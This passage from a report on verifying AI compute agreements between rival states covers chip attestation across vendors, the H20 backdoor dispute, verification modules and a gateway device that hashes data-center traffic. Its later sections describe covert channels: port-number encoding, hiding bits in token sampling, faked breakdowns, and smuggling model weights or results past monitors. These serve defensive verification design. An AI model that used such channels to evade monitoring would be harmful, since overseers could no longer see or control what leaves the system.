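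The first modules are less likely to remain important as capacity grows. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, modules on today's accelerators would cover only about 3 percent of it after three years. The design standard could last much longer, because manufacturers might keep building the same weak module into new servers.

An agreement could address this by setting an end date for each early measure. For example, the Verifier could accept firmware-only evidence from accelerators delivered before 2029 but require a sealed module on later ones. If extending the date required both states' consent, neither state could keep a flawed system merely by refusing to approve its replacement. But if nobody had a suitable module by 2029, the states would have to extend the date or stop installing new accelerators.

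Koopmanschap and Barten include the option of switching off chips that nobody can verify and continuously checking that they stay off. The share of capacity lost depends on the same growth rates. If capacity grows 3.3 times a year, switching off every accelerator delivered by December 2026 would remove 30 percent of capacity at the end of 2027, but only about 3 percent at the end of 2029. If it grows 1.5 times a year, the loss would still be 30 percent at the end of 2029. An agreement that slowed AI development could reduce demand for new chips, so the old ones would remain important for longer than past growth suggests.

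## Verifying mixed fleets of American and Chinese chips

An agreement between rival states will have to cover accelerators from several vendors. Suppose State A runs Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators, while State B runs Huawei's Ascend accelerators and older Nvidia chips. Each state has to produce evidence that the other accepts. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, notes that even a single company, Anthropic, uses all three of State A's chip types.

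The post argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip that holds them. Verification has the same weakness. If State A has 10,000 Trainium accelerators about as fast as H100s, and State B cannot trust their records, State A could train a model above the 10^25 limit on them in about two and a half weeks, even if its Nvidia GPUs provided perfect evidence.

### What the vendors document

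Nvidia documents its chips' security features the most. Its accelerators have had device keys, signed firmware and attestation since the Hopper generation, and Nvidia says confidential computing now covers the whole Vera Rubin rack. State B's older Nvidia chips vary in their security features. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export controls, is a Hopper chip, but the A100 predates Nvidia's confidential computing.

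Google uses both an on-die block and a separate chip. *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (Google Cloud, 2024) identifies the on-die block as Caliptra, the open root of trust for processors, GPUs and TPUs. A separate Titan chip on the motherboard checks the software that starts the server. Google put Caliptra inside the chip because an attacker can bypass an external root of trust by tampering with the slow connection to it. But Google designed this system to stop dishonest employees and outside attackers, whereas State B would also have to worry about Google itself.

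Since Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, Google has also offered a hardened platform that runs only attested workloads and has servers authenticate each other before exchanging encrypted data. Google considers this comparable to typical confidential computing. But according to elsiejang1, a Google representative confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator itself.

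Google announced the TPU 8tx, a chip for confidential computing, in November 2026. Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* (2026) reports that the chip isolates data and model weights even while using them. It has the same silicon as Google's TPU 8t but works with an AMD server processor. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that AMD's security technology checks each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. State B would therefore have to trust two American companies. Researchers have already defeated AMD's protections with physical attacks. Key security details remain unpublished, and in mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8tx as "coming soon".

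Less is public about Trainium. Amazon's Nitro system isolates customers from each other and can attest a server's software before a customer releases the keys to a model. But elsiejang1 found no documented protection on the Trainium chip equivalent to Nvidia's. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to extend its encrypted data flow to Trainium2. That extension would not by itself let a rival state check the chip.

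*Ascend-CC* (2024), a paper by Huawei researchers, proposes a design for Ascend accelerators that does not require trust in the server's main processor. The design encrypts the data, the model and the programs for individual operations, and it attests each task. Tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 showed little slowdown. This is a research design, so the Ascend accelerators in State B's data centers may not have these protections.

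Engineers from Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore built a similar design into a real accelerator. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the added circuits took up less than 1 percent of the chip and slowed training by less than 5 percent. This was also a research prototype, and the engineers wrote that turning it into a product would take significant work.

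The Graphcore prototype's root of trust was a separate chip on the board. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this chip and the accelerator was open to physical attack, as were the unencrypted links between accelerators. They recommend moving the root of trust onto the die and encrypting the links between accelerators. They did not test a sealed enclosure, which is how flexHEG would protect a separate chip.

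The root of trust generates its secret inside the chip at the end of manufacturing, and the design assumes that an attacker may control the factory. This would suit an agreement between rivals, because when a vendor generates the keys and writes them into its chips, a rival state has to trust the vendor not to keep copies.

| Accelerator | Device identity and secure boot | Attestation | Confidential computing | Encrypted links between accelerators | Source |
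|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Key in fuses and signed firmware | Yes | Yes | No | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin | Key in the chip and signed firmware | Yes | Yes, for a whole rack with Rubin | Yes | NVIDIA |
| Google TPU, from Trillium | Caliptra, for TPUs in general | Yes, for workloads and servers | Similar protection on a hardened platform | Between servers | Google Cloud and Google |
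| Google TPU 8tx | AMD's processor checks each TPU | Through the server | Announced but not yet available | Not specified | Google Cloud and TechRadar |
| Amazon Trainium | For the server | For the server's software | None documented on the chip | Not specified | elsiejang1 |
| Huawei Ascend, research design | Device identity for attestation | For each task | Yes, without trusting the server | Not specified | *Ascend-CC* |
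| Graphcore GC200, research prototype | Separate chip on the board | For the device and the task | Yes, without trusting the server | No | Vaswani and colleagues |

Nvidia's is the only chip family in the two states' fleets with well-documented confidential computing on accelerators already in use. State B would therefore get its best-documented evidence from chips made by State A's vendor.

### What a common attestation format makes uniform

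The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the computer-management industry group DMTF, lets one program request measurements from different vendors' accelerators. The program and the accelerator agree on a version of the protocol and on cryptographic algorithms. They then carry out the usual attestation exchange, in which the accelerator labels each measurement by type, such as firmware or hardware configuration. They can also agree on a key for an encrypted connection. Nvidia already uses SPDM for the H100's confidential computing. The standard supports both Chinese and Western cryptographic algorithms, so neither state would have to adopt the other's.

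RATS, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 architecture for remote attestation, defines other roles in this exchange besides the attester, the verifier and the relying party. They include an endorser, which vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider, which supplies the measurements that approved firmware should produce. RATS also describes two routes for the evidence. An accelerator can send it to the verifier and present the result to the relying party, like a passport, or it can give the evidence to the relying party, which asks the verifier to check it. Under an agreement, State A would probably want the raw evidence as well as the result, so that it could repeat the check.

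With both standards in place, an H20 and an Ascend accelerator could send messages with the same structure to State A. State A could then use the same software to check both signatures and detect old firmware on either chip.

A common format does not make the two signatures equally trustworthy. Huawei would normally act as both endorser and reference value provider for its Ascend accelerators, and State B's government could force it to certify an ordinary computer as one. That computer could then send correctly formatted but false reports of permitted work. State B has the same reason to distrust Nvidia's certificates for State A's GPUs. In ordinary cloud computing, by contrast, the chip vendor and the data center's operator are at least separate parties.

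The format also cannot show how hard a key is to extract, and a signature made with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one.

Apple's use of Google's cloud offers a partial remedy. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. State A and State B could keep a similar ledger of device certificates and compare it with the number of chips leaving each factory. They could also require a second signature from a module that Huawei did not make. This would make a fake accelerator harder to pass off, but it would add little if the module merely signed an operation count that the Ascend accelerator supplied.

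### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged on-die backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It asked Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

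Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He distinguished it from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

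Chinese officials could not confirm this denial from public information, because Nvidia does not publish its accelerators' circuit designs. Reber's argument also counts against the on-die licenses that some researchers propose for agreements, because a license that stops an accelerator when it expires is a kill switch, even if both states know about it and have approved it.

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that China had required new state-funded data centers to use domestic AI chips.

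These steps are weak evidence that the regulator believed its accusation, because China also wants to reduce its dependence on American chips. Reuters also reported in January 2026 that China had approved some purchases of the more powerful H200, after the United States decided in December 2025 to allow its sale. China may tolerate a suspect chip when its companies need the computing power, but it might not accept the chip's signature as evidence in an agreement.

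Nvidia's plan to require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States may add to the suspicion. Reber had described the monitoring software as optional, but it would be mandatory for those companies.

Western governments have been similarly wary of Huawei. In 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission designated the company a national security threat and barred carriers from using federal subsidies to buy its equipment. In Britain, a Huawei-funded center began examining the company's source code and network equipment in 2010, and a board led by British intelligence officials later oversaw its work. In 2019, that board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors had trouble confirming that the code they read matched the software in use. The inspectors had far more access than State A would get from an ordinary attestation.

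### Which parts of a separate module carry over

Supporters of a separate module say it can avoid this dispute because the two states can design its processor together and attach it to any vendor's accelerator. This is true of only some of its parts:

| Part | Work needed for each accelerator family |
|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Little apart from testing |
| Keys, signatures and update approval | Little, once the states agree on a format |
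| Rules | Conversion between number formats and ways of counting operations |
| Connectors and fast links | New circuits for each vendor's links |
| Memory access | The vendor's permission and knowledge of where data are stored |
| Enclosure and cooling | A new physical design for each board, tray or rack |
| Workload translation | Software that turns each vendor's programs into declared operations |

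An agreement would also have to specify how much a four-bit operation counts toward its compute limit. Otherwise, State A could face a stricter limit merely because its newer chips use numbers with fewer bits. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* gives the TPU 8t's peak rate as 12.6 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 TPUs would reach 10^25 operations in about 22 hours, compared with almost six days for 10,000 H100s doing eight-bit arithmetic.

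The physical parts vary much more. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 spreads 384 Ascend accelerators over 16 racks and connects them with optical links. Unlike with an NVL72, an enclosure around one rack would leave fast links exposed. A full group of TPU 8ts contains 9,600 chips, also far too many for one rack.

The system around a chip can change even within one generation. The TPU 8t and 8tx use the same silicon, but Tom's Hardware notes that they have different server processors and network layouts. Google says reusing silicon this way lets it deliver specialized systems in months instead of years. A verification module that connects directly to the accelerator might need only small changes between the two, but a module in the server or network could need a new design each time.

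A PCIe card would be easier to reuse. TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, reports that the TPU 8t has the same type of PCIe connection as the H100. But reading the TPU's memory would still require Google's cooperation, just as reading an Nvidia accelerator's memory requires Nvidia's.

Petrie and Aarne also estimated that tools to translate existing code would take four person-years to build. If each of the four vendors' platforms needed that much work, the tools would take 16 person-years, on top of the 20 for the common language and its checking system.

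The adapters that connect the module to each vendor's chip also create a problem of trust. Huawei's engineers know the Ascend accelerator best, so they would be the obvious people to build its adapter. But State B could then secretly make the adapter send false readings, and the jointly designed processor would sign them. State A would have to inspect each adapter as carefully as the processor itself.

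A separate module is only partly vendor-neutral. The states can agree on one processor and reuse it, which is an advantage over examining a new security block on every die. Aarne and Petrie add that if each bloc supplies its own processor for every module, other countries could trust the result as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. But every new accelerator family needs its own adapter, enclosure and translator. Ansari warns that hardware governance depends on chip manufacturing being concentrated in a few companies, which may end before the necessary mechanisms are ready.

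### A device at the edge of the data center

Cankaya and colleagues would avoid most of this work by monitoring the connection between the data center and the outside world. That connection normally uses Ethernet, whichever accelerators the data center contains. Their proposed Secure Gateway Device records a hash of everything that enters or leaves, and it has no single processor that both states must trust.

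The device would sit where encryption from the outside ends and the data center's internal network begins. A large data center would probably need many such devices, perhaps one for every few thousand accelerators. Suppose State B is the Prover and its Ascend accelerators send an answer to a customer. The answer travels in packets, each of which has a header with addresses and other technical details and a payload with the content. The device would handle the packets as follows:

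1. Before they arrive, each state's own equipment chooses a random number and commits to it, so that it can't change the number later. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. If State A chose 1011 and State B chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither state can control this result, which is why the method is called a coin flip.
2. A component called an Active Warden replaces the header fields that the sender could choose freely. It uses the shared random numbers where a field must be unpredictable and fixed values elsewhere.
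3. The device holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, to remove any message in their timing.
4. A processor computes a hash of the payloads and sends it to State A over an optical fiber.
5. A passive splitter in the fiber gives State B a copy of the light. State B checks that the hash is correct and that nothing else is being sent. An optical isolator prevents it from interfering with State A's copy.
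6. State B's own equipment evens out the timing of the hashes, so that State A's processor cannot use timing to leak State B's data. State A has a splitter after this equipment to confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

Both states can also watch the Active Warden's output and confirm that it used the agreed numbers. Even if the processors are untrustworthy, each state can check what they send, so the states mainly need to trust the splitters and isolators, which are simple optical parts.

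Header rewriting matters because even a harmless field can carry a message. A computer that opens a connection chooses a port number to identify that connection. If it chooses 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one, each connection carries one secret bit. At 1,000 connections per second, this leaks about 10 megabytes a day. The Active Warden replaces the chosen port with a random one and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right computer.

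Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months with commercially available parts. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record and timestamp trades. But the complete device is still only a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the 100 gigabits per second of a typical link at the edge of a data center.

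### Challenging the record later

State B would keep the original data and State A would keep the hashes. State A could later choose a hash to check and require State B to show that a declared workload produced the corresponding data.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet contains one token of a model's answer. One customer's prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next produces 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. When State A challenges that hash, State B sends both prompts, the answers and the declared model to a separate verification facility. The facility runs the model again and recreates the 150 packets without revealing the prompts or the model to State A. If their hash matches State A's record, the declared model probably produced the answers.

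The hashes could reveal private data if each one covered too little text, because State A could hash every possible short answer and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could guess sequences of up to about seven meaningful tokens within a month. Having each hash cover 100 packets removes this risk.

They also estimated the storage needed for a data center with 100,000 Hopper GPUs. Hashing every token separately would give the Verifier 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives for this would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Larger hash groups and better storage formats would considerably reduce the storage needed.

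Mixed fleets complicate the replay because different accelerators can round the same calculation differently, which can change a token and therefore the hash. The verification facility would need Ascend accelerators to repeat State B's work and TPUs or Trainium accelerators to repeat State A's, unless software could imitate them exactly. State A wouldn't have to trust the Ascend accelerators in the facility, because similar network taps could control what they receive and send. But it would have to let State B place some of State A's accelerators there too, and export controls might restrict this.

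### How much 3,200 challenges can find

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random challenges find at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 challenges when 0.1 percent of the records are false:

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96 percent

The total number of records makes little difference, as with inspections of enclosures, but 0.1 percent of a large data center's traffic is a lot of data. In the storage example, the data center sends out about 40 gigabytes per second. If 0.1 percent of that were stolen data, the owner could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about seven hours.

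An owner who needed to smuggle out only one such model in a year could do it by falsifying fewer than one in a million records, and 3,200 challenges would then have only about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a false one. State A would need almost 4 million challenges for a 95 percent chance. Automated replay might make that possible, but 3,200 challenges are enough only if misreporting is fairly frequent.

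The calculation also assumes that the replay detects every false record. AI models choose among likely tokens partly at random, and small rounding differences make an exact replay difficult. An owner can hide information in the variation this leaves, about 0.1 bits per token by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second. Software that gives identical results on every run could nearly close this channel, and Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's 2026 release of such software as evidence that it can work at scale.

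Faked breakdowns are a much smaller leak. An owner could send up to 13 bits each time by cutting off an answer at a chosen token and blaming a hardware fault. At a normal failure rate of 96 a day, the leak would be about one kilobit a day.

A bigger limitation is that the device does not count operations. State B could carry out a prohibited training run inside the data center without sending anything out. If the replayed work accounted for nearly all the accelerators' time, State A could infer that there was little room for such a run, but it would need accurate figures for how fast each type of accelerator works. Cankaya and colleagues would add taps on the internal network, where the device would again have to handle each vendor's own links.

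The owner might also need to send out very little data. A hidden link of one kilobit per second would take about 250 years to transmit a one-terabyte model, but only 16 seconds for a page of text. If the secretly trained model stayed inside and worked on a scientific or military problem, the useful result might fit on one page.

The scheme assumes that the monitored links are the only way out of the data center. State B controls the building and could install an undeclared cable or a small radio transmitter. It could also signal through the power lines or by varying the facility's heat output. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring of the site to others. State A would therefore need inspectors or trusted sensors throughout State B's data center, including around any verification facility that State B hosts.
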